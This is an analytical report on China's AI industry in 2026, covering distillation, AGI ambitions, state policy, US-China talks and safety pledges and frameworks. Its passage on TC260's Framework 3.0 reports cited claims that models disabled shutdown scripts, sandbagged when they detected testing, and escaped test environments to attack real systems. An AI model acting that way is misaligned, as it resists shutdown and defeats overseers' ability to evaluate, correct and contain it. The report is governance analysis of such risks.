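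Chinese companies also adopt each other's ideas quickly. Z.ai's GLM-5 uses DeepSeek's sparse attention. DeepSeek V4 uses Muon, as Moonshot's K2 did, and a modified version of a method for linking layers proposed by ByteDance researchers. These examples support the "can and will" view's premise that what one Chinese team learns soon reaches the others. ChinaTalk argues, though, that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones, which is hard to establish while the leading American companies keep most of theirs secret.

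### Papers, citations and notable models

Stanford's 2026 AI Index compares the two countries' research. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* gives these figures:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.6% |
| Share of citations | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 |
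| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Notable models, 2025 | 30 | 50 |

The row for the most cited papers is the most informative about quality. In 2021 China had 33 of these papers and the United States had 64, so the American lead shrank from 31 to five in three years. That change makes it difficult to maintain that Chinese researchers mostly copy.

The figures are much weaker evidence of who can build the best model. China's paper count includes DeepSeek's GRPO paper, but the American count omits any innovation that OpenAI keeps to itself. The paper counts also cover every branch of AI, most of which has little to do with large language models. Patent counts reflect how readily companies apply for patents and how readily offices grant them. A model can also count as "notable" even if it was trained partly on Claude's answers.

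### Tighter defences as a test

American companies have spent much of 2026 making distillation harder. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to an article from Fudan University that cites April reporting by Bloomberg. OpenAI says its own testers' attempts to recover hidden reasoning used to succeed 54 per cent of the time and now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find workarounds. Anthropic also now charges for requests that Claude refuses on suspicion of distillation.

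If IFP is right and these defences hold, the lag should grow from about 6.5 months towards 13. In the harshest case, Chinese models would make no progress for six or seven months while their developers learned to match without distillation what they had achieved with it. The slowdown should be milder than that, because the developers still have the data they collected earlier and can distil other companies' models. Tom's Hardware cites a report in The Information that DeepSeek is also struggling with the new restrictions. The evidence so far is thin. Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.5 fits IFP's estimate, but Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai all released new models in October and November, probably trained at least partly on data collected before the defences tightened.

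The November chip rule could slow some of the same companies, so developers that train mostly on chips in China should provide clearer evidence. Outsiders can also compare the models' answers. If Moonshot has switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models, Kimi's answers should start to resemble theirs more and Claude's less.

A direct test would be better still. A Chinese developer could publish a full record of its post-training data, or let an outside team repeat the post-training from its published base model using no data produced by American models. If the repeated version performed nearly as well as the original, distillation would have been convenient but not necessary. ByteDance and Tsinghua have already released enough for others to repeat their work on a small scale. Nobody has done this for a model the size of Kimi K3, and it would be expensive.

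## Whether the companies and the state aim at the most advanced AI

Several leading Chinese developers have told staff, investors or the public that they are trying to build AGI. The Chinese government talks much more about getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI than about AGI. It has announced no national project to build AGI, but it has let the companies pursue their own AGI projects.

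### What the companies say they are for

AGI has been DeepSeek's stated goal from the start. In April 2023 High-Flyer, Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, announced that it would "explore the essence of AGI", and a month later it made DeepSeek an independent research group, according to Fortune (2025). In May 2026 Liang told prospective investors that AGI was a primary goal and that research would come before revenue, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances*.

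Much more detail came out in July, when an alleged transcript of Liang's four-hour meeting with investors spread online. Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, a translation of selected answers, warns that Liang has not confirmed it. But the transcript seems largely genuine, because its main message matches the May report and, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026), DeepSeek paused its next funding round days after the remarks went viral.

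In the transcript, Liang says that each DeepSeek model should first of all help the company build the next one, which he considers the fastest route to AGI. He thinks AGI still requires continual learning, in which a model keeps acquiring knowledge after its training ends, but he admits that nobody has found a method that works. He does not expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, but thinks progress could speed up as AI does more of the research. Chan found that Chinese companies generally expect rapid self-improvement to be a long way off. Liang gives no date, but he is already organising DeepSeek around the idea.

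DeepSeek may be serious about building AGI but not in much of a hurry to build it first. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked minutes, reports that Liang expects the United States to stay ahead in ability for now while China supplies cheap AI to the world. His researchers rarely work overtime and can spend at least half their time on projects they choose.

Liang's conduct mostly fits his words. He personally provided about $3 billion, or 40 per cent of DeepSeek's first 50 billion yuan of funding, and the company put so little effort into its consumer products that it considered closing them in 2025. But he also has a less ambitious fallback. He told investors that DeepSeek could support itself by selling access to its models if technical progress stopped.

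Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, went further in September 2025, telling the company's cloud conference that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was superintelligence, which would improve itself and surpass people. Two months later, in the remark Colville reports, he said AI would not surpass people for "a very long time". Wu can hold both views if he thinks superintelligence is distant but worth working towards. He also had a commercial reason to talk about it at the cloud conference, because Alibaba rents out computing power and benefits when customers expect to need more.

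Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told staff at the end of 2025 that he wanted to overtake companies such as Anthropic and lead the world in AGI, according to Chinese press reports. ByteDance set up the Seed Edge programme in January 2025 for long-term AGI research, with its own compute and less frequent performance reviews. Z.ai has long described its mission as teaching machines to think like humans, and Tang Jie's July plan for AGI research continued that mission.

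Baidu is an exception. Its founder, Robin Li, said in 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away, and he has urged Chinese companies to build useful applications instead of ever more models.

| Developer | Stated aim | Conduct that fits it | Conduct with another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | AGI before profit | Liang's own money; neglect of consumer products | A coding agent comes first, which also brings in revenue |
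| Alibaba | AGI, then superintelligence | 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) pledged in 2025 for three years of cloud and AI infrastructure | Much of this serves cloud customers |
| Moonshot | Leading the world in AGI | Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as K2 | Larger models also win subscribers |
| Z.ai | Machines that think like humans | GLM-5.5 planned at about 3 trillion parameters | Coding customers want better models too |
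| ByteDance | Long-term AGI research, among other aims | Seed Edge; Wu Yonghui hired from Google DeepMind | Doubao and Seedance need researchers as well |

Most of this conduct, such as training larger models and hiring famous researchers, would also make sense for a company that only wanted good products. DeepSeek's neglect of its popular chatbot is better evidence of an interest in AGI because it drives away customers. ByteDance's decision to set compute aside for research with no product in view is also better evidence, though ByteDance is rich enough to do this without making AGI its main purpose.

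### What the state says and funds

The Chinese government's main AI policy is "AI+" (or "AI Plus"), which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out in August 2025. It aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, in fields that include science, industry, consumer goods and public services. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues the policy. In their recommendations for the plan, Party leaders called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in six technologies, which included chips and basic software but not AGI.

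This emphasis on economic uses grew after DeepSeek-R1. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write that the government increasingly treated AI as a source of economic growth, encouraged its adoption at home and sought independence from foreign suppliers.

Chinese leaders have occasionally mentioned AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, said that China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", a description that fits ChatGPT. The government's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, an ambitious goal but one that a country could achieve without building AGI.

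State money for the leading developers looks modest beside what they raise privately. State investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in January 2025. According to OhmyNews, DeepSeek alone raised about 150 billion yuan in 2026, with about 50 billion in its first round and about 100 billion in October, after the summer's pause. Liang told his investors that the government "won't give me a single cent". But the state-backed China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund was due to be a lead investor in DeepSeek's first round, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026). ChinaTalk suggests that Liang may have meant the state would not rescue DeepSeek if it failed, and buying shares is also different from giving a grant.

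A policy centred on applications is weak evidence about whether the state aims at AGI. The government may see no need to fund AGI research while private investors are paying for it. Wider use of AI also gives developers revenue to spend on training. And researchers may consider some of their work AGI research even though officials count it as applied. In November 2025 China's industry minister promised support for "world models", which simulate physical surroundings so that robots and self-driving cars can practise in them. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University thinks such training grounds are a key issue in AGI development, according to Colville, but Liang considers them irrelevant to it.

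Beijing has left dozens of companies to compete, which Liang called somewhat wasteful because they all do the same thing with resources spread thin. If Beijing believed that AGI was near and would decide the balance of power, it would probably make them pool their chips for the largest possible training runs. Its reluctance to let them buy Nvidia's H200 also suggests that it is in no hurry. This evidence supports the "will not" view as a description of the state in 2026, but Beijing could also think that AGI is further off and that Chinese chips are the surest way to get there.

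### Xi's speech and the new international organisation

Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, given at the World AI Conference on 17 July, did not mention AGI or superintelligence. He compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, said it was moving from the digital world into the physical one, and praised China's smart devices and factories. This is how people talk about a technology that transforms an economy over many years, and it is very different from how Amodei talks about AI.

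Xi also called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's forum, found no earlier case of him speaking about losing control of AI specifically. She was less sure what he meant. The day before, an essay in the Party's main theoretical journal had treated human control broadly, as preserving human judgement and power and not just preventing AI systems from disobeying. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed that Xi emphasized safety more than Chinese leaders usually do. She thinks Chinese officials saw the dangers of the models themselves as distant while China's were far behind, and have become more attentive as the gap has narrowed. If she is right, progress in Chinese AI could make the government more willing to restrain it.

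Xi also endorsed open source, but with a slogan from the 2017 plan, "open source and openness". ASPI argues that the phrase covers any sharing of research or technology and leaves Beijing free to keep its best models in China.

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based intergovernmental body that Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier, was also launched at the conference. According to ASPI, Foreign Minister Wang Yi presided over the launch on 16 July. WAICO is meant to help developing countries use AI, build a shared open-source ecosystem and spread good practice in governing the technology. Xi also offered 5,000 training places over five years and AI weather warnings for 30 countries.

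Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes WAICO as an attempt to counterbalance American influence over global AI rules. Kendra Schaefer thinks it could also draw developing countries towards Chinese technology, though she wants to see a broader range of members before concluding that it is working. WAICO could hardly limit the most advanced AI without the United States, where most of the best models come from.

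### China's answer to the call to slow down

The Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's September essay as fearmongering. The state-run Global Times called it "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The same weekend, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI in the hands of "hostile forces", including threats to China's political system. So Chinese officials and Amodei were each worried about AI in the other's country, which doesn't give either side a reason to slow down alone.

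President Trump rejected the slowdown too. He called the campaign for it a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. The Brussels Times opinion article *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that China had good reasons of its own to refuse, because its models were catching up, it was adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, and a slowdown would have capped its progress just as those advantages began to matter.

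That argument depends on the kind of slowdown. Suppose American models gain two points a month on some index of ability and Chinese models are six months, or 12 points, behind. If both countries agree to halve their speed, the Chinese models stay 12 points behind and the lag doubles to 12 months. If they instead agree on a ceiling at the current American level, Chinese developers can reach it in six months and erase the American lead. Beijing should therefore much prefer a ceiling to a speed limit, and Washington should prefer a speed limit.

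Amodei's proposal was worse for China than either of these because it came with tighter chip controls. Beijing's rejection of that package is weak evidence of what it would do if offered equal terms. Some Chinese experts want a joint slowdown. Zeng Yi called for one in the *People's Daily* in January and recommended arranging it through Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

### What the 2026 talks produced

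Before 2026, China and the United States had held only one round of official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* blames the lack of progress partly on the Chinese delegation being led by foreign ministry officials instead of technical experts. Later in 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

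Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time.

| Meeting | Result | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | An agreement to start an official dialogue on AI | Subjects and date |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" due to meet by November; a channel for AI incidents | Who runs the channel and what counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in major military operations, by the American account | Any written text |

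In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plan as a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The two rivals can discuss this more easily than limits on their own models, since neither government wants terrorists or criminals to have powerful ones. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China welcomed the end of a two-year freeze.

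*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the November deadline for U.S.-China AI talks, and *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) describes the channel for handling incidents. Bessent said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving its models. Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

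Bessent announced the Shenzhen agreement on television on 20 November, the day after the two presidents met. He said that no *major* military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement is not in any of the written statements, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out. In the Chinese account, Xi said more generally that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

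None of these agreements limits the models that either country may train. Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American companies had to keep their lead. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published before the May meeting, McGuire predicted that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and recommended narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls. The talks have so far produced as little as McGuire expected, but that doesn't show that China is the reason, because the American government hasn't wanted a limit either.

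### Whether regulation holds developers back

Beijing slowed its own AI companies in 2023, when the first approvals delayed new models by three to six months, as Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk. Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot that March and opened it to the public at the end of August. A delay of that length would explain much of the current lag if it still happened.

Regulatory approval no longer delays new models as it did in 2023. Sheehan says that approvals were essentially licences then and have since become more like registration. Companies still spend many hours on the required tests, most of them on political and social content, but regulators rarely stop a model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 two months apart, which it could not have done under the delays of 2023.

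Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express that the approvals also apply to services for the public in mainland China. Regulators can inspect how a company trained the model behind such a service, but a company that keeps a model for its own researchers doesn't need to register it for public use. Liang wants DeepSeek's models to be useful to DeepSeek before anyone else. If that plan worked, the most important advances could happen inside the company before any regulator looked at the model.

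Still, Beijing has the power to restrain these companies when it wants to. In July 2026 new rules on chatbots with humanlike personalities took effect, requiring a security assessment for platforms whose chatbots have more than 100,000 monthly users. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all stopped letting users create such chatbots before the deadline, ASPI reports, although users had made more than 8 million on ByteDance's platform by May 2024. The companies gave up a popular product within three months of the rules' publication. Beijing has not asked them to stop work on their best models, which would be a far greater loss to them.

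China restrains what its companies release and sometimes accepts slower AI progress to support its chip industry, but there is no public sign that it unilaterally limits training. It is unknown whether China would agree to limit training jointly with other countries, because nobody with the power to make such a deal has offered one.

### What would show the state's intentions

State funding for one very large training run would be strong evidence that Beijing wants the most advanced AI. Beijing could afford it. A run of 10^27 operations would be ten times the level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $1.7 billion, a fifth of the national AI fund. It would also need around 400,000 H100s for three months, about 9 per cent of the chips that the Institute for Progress thinks Chinese companies can use. Those chips are scattered among many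 owners at home and abroad, so an order for rival companies to pool them would be a clearer signal than a new fund, and harder to hide.

A sudden decision to let companies buy as many H200s as they wanted would be weaker evidence of the same thing, since the companies might use the chips to serve customers.

Evidence of restraint would have to cover the training of models as well as their release. The clearest evidence would be a joint limit that China and the United States could each check, for example by counting the chips in the other's large data centres and letting outside evaluators watch training runs. Amodei has proposed such evaluators for American companies, but Chinese rules give no outsider this role. If Beijing refused inspections under a limit that applied equally to both countries and left export controls unchanged, it would be much harder to argue that China was willing to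 slow down.

The incident channel is an easier test. The two governments could publish what counts as an incident and who must report it. One of them would then have to report something embarrassing about its own models. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

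## What the developers have promised on safety and what the law requires

Chinese developers have made several voluntary safety promises since 2024. Two of the ten developers signed the earliest, which is the only one that requires a company to say in advance when it would stop building or releasing a model. Chinese law requires more of developers than these promises do, but its requirements mostly cover the content their chatbots produce for the public.

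### Pledges from Seoul to Paris

Sixteen AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese one. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, each company promised to assess its models' risks at every stage, set thresholds for the most severe risks and explain how it would stay below them. If it couldn't stay below them, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" (quoted in MLex, 2025).

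The companies' deadline for publishing their frameworks was the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Three days earlier, British officials added MiniMax and the Beijing startup 01.AI to the list of signatories in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues found that none of the Chinese signatories had done what they promised, but also that compliance was patchy worldwide.

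In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance published a domestic set of promises signed by seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The alliance is part of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that also tests models. The companies agreed to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be transparent about their models, and advance research on frontier safety, including the safety of agents and robots.

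These six promises cover the same subjects as the Seoul commitments, which Elmgren and colleagues say they closely mirror. But none of the six includes a threshold or a duty to withhold a model, so a signatory could keep all of them and still release a model that its own tests had found dangerous.

The alliance's July 2025 update didn't add a threshold either. Signatories now promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields" and to assess misuse in high-risk settings. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* points out that the text no longer mentions agents or robots and doesn't define frontier risks. Signatories also make a seventh promise, to take part in international discussions. The five new signatories, none of them a leading developer of large models, were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE.

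Sources disagree about whether DeepSeek dropped out. Elmgren and colleagues write that it was conspicuously absent from the second round. A reader replied beneath their article that the "second round" was only a plan for future work, which no company had yet been asked to sign, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original promises. Concordia AI describes the five newcomers as joining the original 17, which also suggests that DeepSeek had not withdrawn. CAICT published summaries of 43 common practices from the disclosures, but Concordia AI found them too generic to give much insight into any one company.

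CAICT released the update at a session that the China AI Safety and Development Association ran at the World AI Conference. At the session, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning agency, confirmed for the first time that the association had government support. The association's Chinese name means "network", which describes it better. It links Tsinghua University, where it has its address, with CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is its main spokesperson.

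The association's founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could threaten human existence, but the association cannot impose them on companies. In 2024 China's leaders called for an "AI safety supervision system". According to Elmgren and colleagues, many observers expected a body that would test models in China, not one that works mainly on diplomacy. Diplomacy became harder in March 2025, when the United States put the Beijing Academy on a trade blacklist.

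The industry alliance has a separate pledge on agent safety, which 13 companies signed, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

No Chinese company was among the first signatories of the latest international pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) names all ten companies that signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Developers that sign the call promise to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts test the models and build in ways to interrupt them, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The signatories also agreed to collect non-sensitive test results in a public repository.

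This absence is weak evidence of what Chinese developers think about safety. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments didn't sign either, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes. The Paris Call is still open to new signatures, but if Labenz is right that Chinese companies leave safety standards to the government, they may wait for Beijing to sign first.

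Some people at these companies have gone further than their employers. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, signed the Shanghai Consensus of July 2025, in which Chinese and foreign scientists called for red lines that outsiders could verify. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and Tencent contributed to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November 2026 report for the World Internet Conference. The report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. These recommendations are close to what the Seoul signatories promised, but they don't commit any of the contributors' companies.

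### How a frontier safety framework works

In a frontier safety framework, a developer states which severe risks it will test for and how, which results it would consider unacceptable, and what it will do if a model produces such a result. Without the last part, the framework doesn't commit the developer to act on a bad test result.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe AI risks in July 2025. It covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, AI research that escapes human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For each risk, it sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line beyond which the risk is intolerable. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model with routine monitoring. Between the lines, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control how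 people use the model. Above the red line, it should suspend development or deployment.

The approach follows what Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, calls the "45-degree law". Under this law, a model's safety should improve as fast as its ability, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees.

Suppose, for example, that a developer sets its yellow line for hacking at one complete attack in ten attempts on "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulation that the British testers use. Kimi K3 completed one in July, so under that threshold Moonshot would have had to strengthen its safeguards and restrict access. The developer might set its red line at completing most attempts against a network with active defenders.

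The number of attempts matters as much as the score. A model that completes the attack 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 95 per cent chance in 60. A developer could therefore stay below its own yellow line by giving the model fewer attempts, unless the framework also fixes the number.

Moonshot can't control how people use an open-weight model, so it would have to act before publishing the weights. It should therefore probably draw its yellow line lower than a company that keeps its models on its own servers should.

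Shanghai AI Laboratory can apply the framework to its own Intern models, but it can't make Moonshot or Alibaba adopt it.

### Which companies have one

None of the nine companies is known to have published a framework of its own by early December 2026. Z.ai and MiniMax promised to when they signed the Seoul commitments, and both are nearly two years late. The other seven never signed, so they haven't broken a promise by not publishing a framework.

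Several companies have done some of what a framework would require. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, Alibaba has published a report on its alignment measures, content screening and red teaming (having testers attack a model to find its weaknesses).

| Developer | Nearest thing to a framework |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | A 2025 report on its safety measures |
| Baidu | Staff contributed to the World Internet Conference report |
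| ByteDance | A safety department, announced in October 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Signed the December 2024 promises |
| MiniMax | Promised a framework under the Seoul commitments |
| Moonshot | Removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training |
| StepFun | A co-founder signed the Shanghai Consensus |
| Tencent | Signed the December 2024 promises |
| Z.ai | Promised a framework under the Seoul commitments; reviewed GLM-5.3's security before publishing its weights |

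Moonshot and Z.ai have each held something back without having a safety framework. Neither has said what test result would make it do so again, so customers and governments can't predict what either company will do with its next model.

The biggest change since the October 2025 finding is at ByteDance. On 13 October 2026 Chinese media reported an internal email about a new department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Its head, Yan Lin, reports directly to Wu Yonghui, who runs Seed, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*. The Responsible AI team and some chat model staff are moving into it. The department will write rules for how models should behave, build safety tests and safeguards, and prepare for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Chinese developers have mostly left such work to compliance staff, and this is reportedly the first separate department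 for it at a leading one.

ByteDance plans to hire ten researchers at first, about 1 per cent of Seed's staff, in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose. Teams moving into the department will add to that number. The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports that the department will get computing capacity comparable to that of the teams building the leading models. Seed's own post, as translated in IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*, is vaguer and promises resources in keeping with frontier research.

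Because Yan reports to Wu, the department can raise a problem with the person who decides what Seed builds. But Wu is also responsible for making Seed's models competitive, and ByteDance hasn't said that the department can stop a release. The announcement came three days before Beijing proposed its ban on exporting AI with strong hacking abilities, so it wasn't a response to the published draft. ByteDance has said it will work with outside testers, and any results they publish would be the first good evidence of what the department does.

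### What the law requires before release

Companies have had to register public generative AI services with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), since August 2023. A 2024 technical document from its standards committee, TC260, sets out what the required self-assessment must include. Most of the document became a national standard in 2025.

| Questions put to the model | Minimum number asked | Needed to pass |
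|---|---|---|
| Questions covering 31 listed risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions that it should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions that it should answer | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

Under the test in the last row, a developer cannot pass with a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. The test includes questions about China's political system and history, which the model has to answer acceptably.

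The 31 risks are mainly forbidden political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 in the first test and still pass. Even one accurate recipe for a nerve agent would be too many, though that failure rate may be tolerable for rude remarks. TC260's document advises developers to watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but it includes no test for any of these. According to Concordia AI, CAICT itself has observed that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign ones emphasise frontier risks.

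### Ethics review and incident reports

Registration doesn't cover a model that a company keeps for its own researchers, but a newer rule might. On 2 April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued rules that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees, which must review AI projects before they go ahead. Under the draft, they needed committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version removed that condition, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

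Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by outside experts. China's general rules on research ethics, in force since December 2023, already required such a review for algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and for highly autonomous decision systems used where people's safety is at stake. A leading chatbot could fall into the first group and an advanced agent into the second. But both categories depend on what a system is for rather than how capable it is.

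An organisation can also pay an outside centre to do the first review, though the same centre can't then do the second. How strict the system becomes will depend on standards that CAICT and another state institute are still writing. The public is unlikely to find out whether a company's own committee questions a new model closely or treats the review as a formality.

The incident reporting rules that took effect in November 2025 are narrower, covering only cybersecurity incidents. Most companies that run networks must report a relatively serious incident, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information, to their provincial internet regulator within four hours. Companies that run critical infrastructure have one hour. The duty could apply if an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, but it would not apply if a model deceived its testers in a laboratory, even though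 the developer might learn more from the deception.

TC260 has also issued guidelines for AI emergencies, but they mention frontier risks only briefly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The newsletter also reports that a new AI clause in China's Cybersecurity Law created no new legal requirements. Other countries have similar gaps. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

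China still has no general AI law. Three groups of legal scholars have each drafted one, the latest at Nanjing University in April 2026, but that month two articles in state media argued against passing such a law yet. In August, a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation, The Straits Times reports. Zhang Linghan, who led one of the earlier drafts, argues that Beijing still intends to regulate AI, but by updating many existing laws, according to a summary in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

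### The framework of September 2026

TC260 released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Like the earlier versions, it is guidance that developers can ignore without breaking the law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written about the second version, argues that the CAC uses these yearly updates to keep its influence over AI without rushing to issue new binding rules.

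TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* has become more concrete about loss of control each year. The 2024 version said that future AI might copy itself and seek power, and the 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. Version 3.0 (2026) cites reports that some models have already disabled the script meant to shut them down, and that others have deliberately underperformed when they detected that they were being tested, or broken out of a test environment and attacked real systems. This version also warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement.

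The drafters see problems with both open-weight models, whose developers can't repair every copy, and closed models, whose safeguards outsiders can't easily check. They still call promoting AI innovation the first priority. They also list other countries' export controls among the safety risks, because these can cut off supplies of chips and software, so the document also serves Beijing's trade policy.

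One appendix deals with agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* compares it to a personnel system. Each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves its riskiest actions, and the operator cancels its credentials when the agent is taken out of service.

Another appendix covers risk grading. The second version had introduced five grades, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The grade depends on what people use the AI for, how intelligent it is and how many people use it. If two companies built products on the same model, one to advise millions of hospital patients and the other to sort email in a small office, the hospital product would presumably get a higher grade. A developer with a capability threshold would instead test the model itself and, if it crossed the threshold, protect both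 products.

The Chinese method is better at identifying the risk of using a mediocre model for dangerous work, but worse at identifying a model that would be dangerous whoever used it. This is especially true of open-weight models, because nobody knows all their uses when the developer publishes them. A model's intelligence affects its grade, but the framework sets no level of ability at which a developer must test whether the model could help make biological weapons, tell the government or delay a release.

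This guidance is most likely to become law for agents. In May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies issued a policy that listed "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper actions, according to The Standard. TC260 has proposed eight standards for agents and wants to complete six of them within two years. The standard that officials are now drafting would go further because it would be mandatory.

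The final text may be milder than the draft. The draft of regulators' 2026 rules on AI companions required a human to take over the conversation if a user seemed suicidal. The final version requires only "necessary intervention measures" and that the company contact a guardian or emergency contact. Concordia AI concludes that regulators removed requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. Requiring human approval of agents' riskiest actions could raise the same problem.

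### American promises compared

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all published frontier safety frameworks, though they can change them at any time. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little while its competitors continued. OpenAI has said since April 2025 that it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Both positions are hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model at all if the company can't keep its risks below the threshold.

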